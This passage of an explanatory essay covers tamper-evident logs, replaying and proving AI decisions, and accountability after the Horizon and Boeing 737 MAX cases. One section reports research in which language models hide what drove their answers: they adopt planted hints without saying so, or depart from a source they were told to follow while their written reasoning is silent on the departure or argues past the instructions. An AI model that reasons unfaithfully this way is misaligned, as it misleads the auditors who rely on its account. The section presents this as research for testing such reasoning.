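|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application received | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Score of 612, changed to 602 | 7c09 | e2b8 |
| 3 | Caseworker clicks "confirm" | 15d3 | 90fa |
| 4 | Refusal letter sent | c86e | 3b17 |

If the person changes only the score, an auditor who recalculates the links gets e2b8 for entry 2, finds 7c09 in the log, and knows that something is wrong. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

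But the formula is not secret. If the bank has the only copy of the log, the same person can recalculate every link from entry 2 onwards and overwrite the old ones. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second, so even a long log takes little time to rebuild. The new chain is consistent, and an auditor who sees it for the first time has no reason to suspect anything. Digital signatures do not help if the bank holds the signing key, because it can sign the new version too.

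The bank can't rebuild the chain undetected if someone outside the bank already has the link c86e. The rebuilt chain ends in 3b17, and the bank cannot feasibly find a different history that ends in c86e. A hash chain therefore reveals tampering by its owner only if at least one link is kept where the owner can't change it.

### Merkle trees

To check the decorator's score against the latest link in the chain, an auditor needs every later entry, including other applicants' data. In 1979, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised a more convenient structure, the Merkle tree. The bank hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash is left, the root, which changes if any entry changes.

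For a log with four entries, A to D, the bank first hashes each entry. It then combines the hashes of A and B, and those of C and D, and combines the two results to get the root. To prove that B is in the log, the bank supplies A's hash and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor hashes B, combines that hash with A's, combines the result with the hash for C and D, and checks that this gives the root.

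Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 2²⁰ of them, so 20 rounds of pairing reduce it to a single root. The proof for the decorator's entry works as follows:

1. The bank gives the decorator the entry, its position in the log and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree.
2. The decorator's adviser hashes the entry and combines it with the first of the 20 hashes. The position determines which goes on the left.
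3. The adviser combines the result with the second hash, and so on up the tree.
4. After 20 rounds, the adviser compares the result with a root obtained from someone other than the bank.

The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, about as much as a short paragraph. The adviser learns nothing useful about the other million entries, as long as the bank adds a random value to each entry before hashing it. The random value prevents anyone from working out short entries, such as credit scores, by guessing.

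The proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the log contains nothing else about the decorator. The bank could prove the refusal is there without disclosing a later entry in which a supervisor questioned it. To rule that out, an auditor would have to search the whole log, or the bank would need a tree sorted by application number, which can also be used to prove that an entry is absent.

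Merkle trees also make it easy to check that a log has only grown. A short list of hashes can prove that Tuesday's tree contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper used both kinds of proof in *Certificate Transparency* (2013), a design for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Major browsers now reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging, so the technique already works on a large scale.

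### Timestamps and outside witnesses

A bank that rewrites its log can also rewrite the dates. To prevent this, it can send the latest root hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the log. The signature proves that the root hash, and therefore every entry beneath it, existed by that time. The bank could not write a favourable minute of the April meeting in November and claim that it was written in April.

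A timestamp does not rule out that an entry was written before its date. If that matters, the bank can include something in the entry that nobody could have known earlier, such as the root that another organisation published that morning. If documents are timestamped separately, the bank could also write two sets of minutes for the same meeting, one with a discussion of self-employed applicants and one without, get both stamped, and later produce whichever suits it. A single log with a published root makes this harder, because both versions would be in it.

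Timestamping services can make mistakes or collude with their customers. To address this, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking customers' timestamps together in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), so that a false one would not fit with the others. From 1995 Surety, a company they founded, printed a hash in the classified section of The New York Times every week, so a forger would have had to replace newspapers in libraries around the world to backdate a document.

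An outside witness does the same job as the newspaper. The bank might send its root every hour to its regulator, its auditor and a consumer organisation. A year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes, less than one photograph, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The witnesses must also compare the roots they receive. Otherwise the bank could keep two logs and send the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to the consumer organisation.

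The bank could still rewrite anything recorded since it last sent a root, so if it sends roots hourly, it has up to an hour to make changes. A mismatch also proves only that something changed, not what the original entry contained or who altered it, and the cause may be innocent, such as a badly restored backup. Witnesses who hold only roots cannot replace lost data either. If a newspaper had printed the root of Fujitsu's archive in February 2004, the inquiry could have checked any copy of the Marine Drive files that turned up, but none for that date turned up. Protecting against loss requires complete copies in more than one organisation, which is more expensive and exposes more people's data.

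### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If Horizon recorded a deposit twice, a hash chain would have preserved both entries, and the subpostmaster would have faced a false record with a mathematical guarantee that nobody had altered it. Courts might find such a record more convincing than they should. Cryptography also can't show that the system logged every event. If the bank's software doesn't record a caseworker's failed attempts to overrule the model, the log will omit them even if nobody has altered it.

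Independent sensors can reveal some false entries. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators could check the operator's account against the cabin camera and the tablet's own data. The sensors have to be independent in practice. If the camera and the tablet had taken the time from one faulty clock, both would have recorded the same wrong time.

Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries. Suppose the scoring model numbers every score it produces, and a separate program logs what the caseworkers do with them. If the second log goes from 5,211 to 5,213, somebody has to explain what happened to 5,212. This works only if the number is assigned before the entry can disappear. A gap is also visible only if later entries follow it, so sequence numbers don't reveal that the end of a log has been cut off. The usual remedy is for the system to write an entry at regular intervals even when nothing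 has happened, so that the absence of an expected entry suggests a problem.

**Reconciliation** means comparing the log with records that someone else keeps for other reasons. If the company that prints the bank's letters charges for 1,204 refusal letters in a month and the log contains 1,203 refusals, one is missing from the log. In the invented Horizon example, the customer's bank would show one deposit of £1,000 where Horizon showed two. Reconciliation is probably the best defence against honest errors, because the other organisation has its own reasons to get the figure right. It fails if the faulty system supplies both records. If Horizon had sent the duplicate deposit on to the customer's bank, the two records would have matched, and the investigator would have had to ask the customer.

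### What would have helped the subpostmasters?

Fujitsu had some of these protections. It stored a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, for each file in its archive and verified the checksum when retrieving the file. But Fujitsu held both the files and the checksums, and a checksum could protect data only after the data reached the archive. The table gives estimates of what hashing would have added if outsiders had held the root hashes.

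| Failure | Effect of hashes and outside witnesses | What else it required |
|---|---|---|
| A bug created a false shortfall | None, as they would have preserved the false figure | Comparison with banks' and customers' records |
| Fujitsu staff altered an existing entry | Exposed the change, if a witness held an earlier root | A log of who made the change and why |
| Fujitsu staff inserted an entry that seemed to come from the branch | None by themselves | A signature that only the branch could produce |
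| Tapes failed and a courier lost one | Proved which surviving copies were genuine | More copies |
| An extract omitted transactions or fields | Helped a recipient who had the complete entries and their sequence numbers | A right to the full data |
| The Post Office withheld evidence of bugs | None | Disclosure |

The technical tools would have made the most difference to remote access. If each branch had signed its transactions with a key that Fujitsu did not have, a transaction inserted from outside would have lacked a valid signature. The Post Office would have found it much harder to deny that such insertions were possible, and a subpostmaster could have asked for a list of them. Fujitsu could still have corrected accounts, which it sometimes had good reason to do, but its corrections would have been distinguishable from the branch's own transactions.

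Software bugs probably caused more of the false shortfalls, and the useful remedy for those was to reconcile Horizon's data with the records of the Post Office's clients, which included banks, utilities and the vehicle licensing agency. An investigator could have compared a disputed transaction with the client's record of it. Subpostmasters had no access to most of these records and usually could not make the comparison alone, so it depended on someone at the Post Office considering that Horizon might be wrong.

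The last failure in the table had little to do with record-keeping. A company can have complete and unaltered data and still withhold it, as a carmaker may do after a crash. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. This was easier because the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, had warned in writing that its expert witness from Fujitsu knew of bugs in Horizon and had not mentioned them in his statements to courts. The advice remained intact in the Post Office's files, but the convicted subpostmasters did not learn of it until 2020.

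## Can a past decision be replayed or explained?

An intact log can show that the bank's system gave the decorator a score of 612. An auditor may also want to know whether the system would give that score again, whether the score was right, and what led to it. In a **replay**, the auditor runs the same version of the system on the recorded inputs and checks for the same output. In **re-performance**, the auditor reaches a result by another method, for example by asking an experienced underwriter to judge the decorator's bank statements without seeing the score. An **explanation** identifies what made the system give this output rather than another.

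Replaying a decision can fail to reveal a flaw in the model. Model 4.2 would probably return 612 every time, even though it underrates people with irregular earnings. The underwriter might approve the loan but could not say where the model had gone wrong.

### Why one prompt can give different answers

Replaying a conventional scoring model's decision mostly requires having kept the right files. Replaying a language model's output is harder. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' statements and recommend a decision. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. An operator can switch off this random sampling so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Even then, most services do not always give the same answer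 to the same prompt.

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A language model computes many long sums to score each possible next token. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which shifts the scores very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

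*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a language model can answer the same request differently mainly because the number of other people using the server varies. This changes the batch in which the request is processed, and a customer can neither see nor control it. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's processors finish their work, but a server normally produces exactly the same output when given exactly the same batch.

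The lab switched off random sampling and gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

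Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference wouldn't bother anyone. But a borderline loan applicant might strongly object if the recommendation depended on how busy the server was.

The fix slowed the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Engineers have since reduced this overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) avoids those routines by controlling the shape of each batch, and produced 15% to 324% more output than the routines did.

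A "deterministic" setting may also fail to produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four such configurations of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. Three of the four gave perfectly matching results with one Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with a Gemma model. The researchers compared the raw scores, so not every mismatch would have changed the text. Their own program, which they formally verified, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. An auditor should therefore ask for test results on the model that the bank uses.

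### What a replay needs

A bank may not need the slower routines if it records enough about each run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly on ordinary software when five things were known:

- the type of chip
- the exact model file
- how the system divided the work among chips
- the version of every piece of software
- the batch size at each step

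The first four rarely change while a system is running, and the batch size is only one number per step. The method failed for a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Even moving between two releases of Nvidia's software, with the same model and chip, changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

An auditor can replay a random sample of decisions. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among *k* replays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 replays would give a 96% chance of catching one. Random sampling is a good way to check the bank, but it doesn't help the decorator, who would have to ask for a replay of one particular case.

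The model may no longer exist, however. Suppliers retire old versions, and a bank that uses a model over the internet cannot rerun a retired one. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, and then the name in the log does not identify which version ran. The bank can reduce both risks by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to keep each version for as long as an applicant can bring a claim. Replaying a decision by a system that keeps learning, such as Matthias's lifts, requires a saved copy of the system's state at the moment of the decision.

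Outside data can change too, so the replay should use the recorded copy of the decorator's credit agency file rather than a new one. This tests the bank's calculation but not the agency's data. If the system is an AI agent, the auditor must also block real actions, such as sending the decorator a second refusal letter.

If a replay gives a different answer, the auditor cannot assume that anyone tampered with the record. But if 30 out of 100 replays recommend approval, the auditor has learned that the original refusal was partly due to luck.

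### Proving that the bank followed its rule

The supplier might refuse to let an outsider run its model at all. In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using cryptographic commitments to solve this problem. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the contents and the bank cannot change them, but the bank can later open the envelope for anyone to check. In practice, the bank might publish a hash of the document combined with a secret random value.

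For the loan, the scheme would work as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its rule, consisting of model 4.2 and the pass mark of 620.
2. When it decides the decorator's case, it publishes one commitment to the input data and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.
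4. If the decorator sues, the court can order the bank to open the envelopes.

Roughly speaking, the bank also commits to the intermediate figures in its calculation. The checker, or a procedure that replaces the checker, then issues random challenges, and the bank's replies must be consistent with the figures it committed to. If the bank cheated, its replies would almost certainly be inconsistent with them.

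Anyone can then confirm that the bank used the same rule for every applicant and chose it before it knew who the applicants were. A proof can also show that the rule has a particular property, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if their recorded gender had been different.

Some rules involve chance, as in the American lottery for immigration visas. Software can derive all its random choices from one recorded starting number, called a seed, which makes the draw repeatable. But an official who controls the seed could try thousands of seeds until a favoured applicant wins. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest making the seed by combining numbers from several sources, including one from the applicant and one that the agency committed to in advance.

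Even with a valid proof, the decorator's refusal would still be unfair, because the rule the bank correctly followed was a bad one. Like a hash chain, the proof could not show that the input data was true. It also covers only what software does, so if the rule leaves the final decision to the caseworker, the proof omits the step that matters most for human responsibility. The bank could also refuse to open an envelope, though a court might then assume that the contents would hurt the bank's case.

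### How far do proofs reach in 2026?

Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one for a large language model can be very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a system that takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one prompt of 2,048 tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes another that takes 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, producing a proof for a 200-token refusal letter would take more than eight hours.

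The fastest system that Xia and colleagues reviewed, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so it would take about four seconds to prove the same letter. The systems use different hardware and settings, so they can't be compared exactly, but the difference in speed is enormous. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated such proofs as needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. That rating may soon look too pessimistic for medium-sized models, but Gemma 4 is still far smaller than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Feynman test.

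Proofs can also help an auditor test a secret model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the supplier commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test cases, then proves how well the model did on them without revealing it. If the bank's auditor chose several hundred self-employed applicants whose repayment history was known, the supplier could not adjust the model to suit them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, producing the proof took 131 seconds on a 512-token input, but this covers only the main operations. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

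Special hardware offers an alternative that takes fewer resources. Some chips can run software in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program that ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) favors this approach for language models that help to assess grant applications. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to keep the list of approved programs. The agency that awards the grants would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list.

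### What would have changed the outcome?

None of these proofs would show the decorator why the bank refused. A common answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the case that would have changed the result. The bank might write, "You would have been approved if your monthly income had been £2,300 instead of £2,150." The bank can find this out by running the model on altered inputs, without anyone needing to understand the model's internal workings. It must use the version that made the decision, which is another reason to preserve that version.

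Several counterfactuals may be true at the same time, and they point to different people:

| The decorator would have been approved if... | Who this points to |
|---|---|
| monthly income had been £150 higher | The decorator |
| the bank had averaged income over twelve months instead of three | Whoever at the bank chose the setting |
| the same income had come from a salaried job | The supplier's engineers |
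| the pass mark had still been 600 | The risk committee |

A bank that is legally required to give an explanation would probably choose the first, because it sounds like helpful advice and doesn't imply that the bank was at fault. An auditor should ask for the others as well.

A counterfactual describes the model and may be a poor guide to the world. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, describes a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. A lender using such a model could truthfully tell an applicant that a better coat would have secured the loan, but buying a coat does not make anyone more likely to repay. Kroll thinks the lender should have rejected the model during testing. He also warns that a wrong output can come with a plausible explanation, which people are too ready to believe because of automation bias.

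### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bank's model wrote that "income is irregular and savings are low", an auditor might take this as the reason for the refusal. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question. *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint suggesting a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to that answer, the paper calculates the share in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. For loans, an auditor could take applications that the model approves, add a note that the branch manager would refuse them, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the note's influence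 when the model switches to a refusal.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged planted hints significantly more often than other models. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. A model may, for instance, answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of those answers must depend on something other than the comparison.

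*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) measured how three models reasoned when they had to follow a source document that opposed their own views. Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and its answer then departed from the source, in 65.1% of cases overall and 97% of those on safety and social topics. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while its reasoning discussed only the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, with 81.3% of its reasoning classified as faithful.

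The 65.1% figure measures failure to follow the source, and in those cases the reasoning included an explanation for the departure. An auditor with the original instructions could see that the model had not followed them and would have a clue to why. GPT-4o's silent departures are worse for an audit because nothing in the text suggests what caused them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the models banks are buying now.

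Other work suggests that no single rate can describe how faithful models' stated reasoning is. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), faithfulness varies with where and how a cue appears. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models may keep writing long after they have reached one. A model can probably recommend refusing a loan without working through any steps, so its stated reasons may be less reliable for that decision than for a long calculation.

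The safest approach is to treat a model's written reasoning as a claim and test it. *Position* (2026) describes a check that changes the factors cited as decisive and runs the model again. For example, if irregular income was decisive, the same yearly total in equal monthly payments should produce a different recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was at best a partial explanation.

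This check cannot find a reason that the model never mentioned. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such reasons by changing details across many cases, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and flagging any characteristic that significantly affects decisions but does not appear in the reasoning. It found several such biases in its hiring tests. This is stronger evidence than anything a model writes about itself, because it is based on the model's actual decisions.

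### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll argues that people call computer systems inscrutable too readily. Someone decided that each system was fit for its purpose, and an investigator can always ask what that person's reasons were, which alternatives they considered and how they tested the system. If nobody can answer, he blames the organisation's choices. He accepts that the mechanisms of systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand, but he calls it malpractice to deploy an inadequate system and then use the excuse that nobody could understand it. He says the same of failing to make a system reproducible when it should be.

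Later work has largely supported him on reproducibility. Randomness in language models that had seemed unavoidable turned out to depend mostly on batch size, and engineers could remove it, though with some drawbacks.

His argument applies less well to large models. No designer can currently choose an equally capable version of a leading language model whose workings people fully understand. Testing is also harder, because a model that can draft contracts, write code and assess loans has no single purpose to judge it against. The people who made the important choices may work for the supplier, while the bank has little information and no power to change the model.

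A bank that scores applicants with a language model could have used a short formula that a caseworker can check by hand. Whoever chose the model decided that its benefits were worth the loss of understanding, and can be asked to justify that decision even if nobody can explain an individual refusal.

### Which test for which kind of responsibility?

**Causal responsibility** calls for replaying the decision, preferably with one thing changed at a time. An ordinary replay shows that model 4.2 gives 612 for the decorator's data. A second run with income averaged over twelve months instead of three would show whether the shorter period made the difference.

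The test for **role responsibility** depends on the role. A commitment with a proof can show that the bank's software applied the rule the risk committee had approved. Re-performance is more useful for the caseworker's role. If other experienced reviewers also miss the problem when given the same screen and the same nine seconds, the bank probably assigned the caseworker a task that nobody could do.

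The evidence needed to establish **legal responsibility** depends on the claim. If the decorator alleges that the bank departed from its own policy, a replay or a proof could show whether it did. Neither would help much with a discrimination claim, because both would only confirm that the bank had applied its model. For that claim, the decorator would need re-performance or counterfactual tests across many applicants.

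**Moral responsibility** requires an explanation that the person could have had before acting. If an auditor discovers in November that the model penalises irregular earnings, that counts against the caseworker only if the caseworker could have found it out before clicking "confirm". The engineers have less of an excuse, because they could have run counterfactual tests before the release.

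## What do aviation's records show about who is responsible?

Aviation regulators require many of the records that an auditor would want from the decorator's bank. Manufacturers document why a piece of software exists, mechanics sign for repairs, and recorders store what an aircraft did in its last minutes. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, such records helped investigators work out within months what had forced both aircraft down, but courts were still hearing disputes in 2026 about who was responsible.

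### Requirements, code and signatures

Manufacturers usually meet regulators' requirements for flight software by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of a failure. Level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26 and level E has none.

At level A, the developer links each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. An auditor can follow these links from a requirement to see whether the developer implemented and tested it, or from a line of code to see why it exists. Developers have to justify or remove any code that they can't trace to a requirement. Someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks.

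These records show that the software meets its requirements. Engineers set those requirements in a separate safety assessment, and a mistake made there carries through every later link. The records cannot show that the requirements were right, just as a proof that the bank followed its own rule cannot show that the rule was a good one.

Maintenance records link people to aircraft more directly. In the United States, a repair entry must describe the work and give its completion date, and the person who approves the work must add a signature and certificate number. Unlike the caseworker's click on "confirm", the signature has a defined meaning. It approves only that work, not the whole aircraft.

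### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit, but many of these keep only the last two hours. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody stopped the voice recorder before it overwrote the sound of the accident, so investigators had no cockpit recording of it. European rules already require new large airliners to keep 25 hours of cockpit sound, and a 2024 US law brings in the same requirement.

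A flight recorder's memory sits in an armoured, insulated unit. It must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. An underwater beacon transmits for 90 days to help searchers find it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A search team recovered the data recorder's memory three days later. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the recorder held 1,790 parameters covering about 69 hours and 19 flights. Searchers found the voice recorder only on 14 January 2019, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

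Indonesian investigators read the data with help from Singapore, the United States and the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau. Boeing also took part, and its engineers presumably knew best what many of the parameters meant. But unlike Fujitsu with Horizon, Boeing did not control which data the investigators saw.

### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for aircraft accident investigations. Their only purpose, as quoted in The Independent, is "the prevention of accidents and incidents". Annex 13 keeps them separate from court proceedings and protects voice recordings and witness statements, unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who is not building a case against them.

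The separation means someone else has to establish blame, often by proving the same facts again. KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose". American law bars claimants from using an NTSB report's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

Aviation applies a similar idea, called just culture, to everyday mistakes. EU law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing the report with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

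Someone still has to decide which mistakes were honest, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat. A just culture policy doesn't bind prosecutors, so staff whose employer agrees not to punish them may still face criminal charges.

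### Lion Air flight 610

The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

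The recorder still held data from earlier flights, so investigators could tell when the fault began. Speed and altitude warnings first appeared on 26 October, and two days later engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle sensor. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the left and right sensor readings differed by about 21°, which they had not done on any earlier recorded flight. The replacement sensor was badly calibrated, and the test after installation had not revealed this.

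MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on the flight to Jakarta, until the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. The recorder then logged one more automatic command, but the stabiliser did not move. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults, but did not mention that they had switched off the motor or that the stick shaker, a stall warning, had vibrated the captain's control column throughout the flight.

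The omissions mattered because mechanics decide what to check based on what pilots report. On the MAX, entering a fault code leads straight to a repair procedure. KNKT found that searching the manual for "IAS Disagree", a speed warning, returned 737 procedures containing at least one of those words. The crew could not have reported the alert that would have pointed to the angle sensors, because it did not work on this aircraft.

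The next morning, MCAS activated as soon as the new crew had fully retracted the flaps. Over about ten seconds, it moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale. The captain then moved it back to 4.7 over five seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet around this time. The crew kept countering MCAS, which activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

The Lion Air flight recorder logged automatic and manual commands separately, so it was clear which movements came from the software. It was harder to identify the people responsible for those movements. Euronews (2019) summarised the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, which involve at least three organisations. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a former head of accident investigation at the FAA said the report also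 confirmed the regulator's inadequate oversight.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Recorder data published by the French accident investigation agency BEA shows the left angle sensor jumping to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second while the right one read about 15°. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS issued its first automatic nose-down command, which lasted nine seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation counted four such commands without pilot input. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at that speed. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, the crew eventually could not counter it.

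Investigators who had the same recordings still disagreed about parts of the explanation. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor data. The NTSB objected that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that Ethiopia had left out the evidence for this. It also said the finding that crews lacked MCAS documentation was misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months before the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) notes that French investigators also criticised the report, and calls the split rare.

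Both sides had some stake in the outcome, since the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft and Ethiopia's government owned the airline. Their argument about the documentation was about what the pilots could have known. The Lion Air pilots had no information about MCAS in their manual or training. Ethiopian Airlines had received some, but that does not prove its pilots understood it well enough to use it in an emergency.

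### What Boeing told the regulator

MCAS probably met its requirements. The main faults were in the requirements and in what Boeing told people about them. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° instead of 0.6°. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included a false sensor reading or the many alerts that came with it.

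Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the FAA group that set pilot training requirements. In March 2016 he asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In November he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now also operated at low speed, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said that he then kept the change from the FAA group, which left MCAS out of its 2017 training report.

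The message is good evidence of what Forkner knew by that date. The word "unknowingly" suggests that his earlier statements were honest, so the case against him depended on what he did next. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change.

Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors also recorded that other employees had told different FAA officials about the wider use of MCAS. Both organisations therefore had the information, but not in the offices that decided on training. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Someone more senior than Forkner must have approved that promise.

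### Who answered for the crashes?

The main American proceedings ended as follows:

| Date | Person or company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing, charged with conspiring to defraud the United States | Prosecutors deferred the case; Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion |
| March 2022 | Forkner, charged with defrauding airlines | A jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts |
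| September 2022 | Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accused of misleading investors | Paid $200 million and $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings |
| November 2025 | Boeing, on the 2021 charge | A judge dismissed the case after a new agreement worth $1.1 billion |
| August 2026 | Boeing, sued by the family of a UN engineer | A jury awarded $29 million |

Of the sum Boeing agreed to pay in 2021, about $1.77 billion compensated airlines and $500 million went to the victims' families. Boeing admitted responsibility for misleading statements by two employees. Prosecutors charged only Forkner, and his trial was about money that airlines paid for the aircraft. No American court has tried an individual for the deaths.

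A timeline in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* shows how the company avoided a trial. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached its 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, but a judge rejected it that December. In May 2025 they agreed that the department would drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the new terms let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

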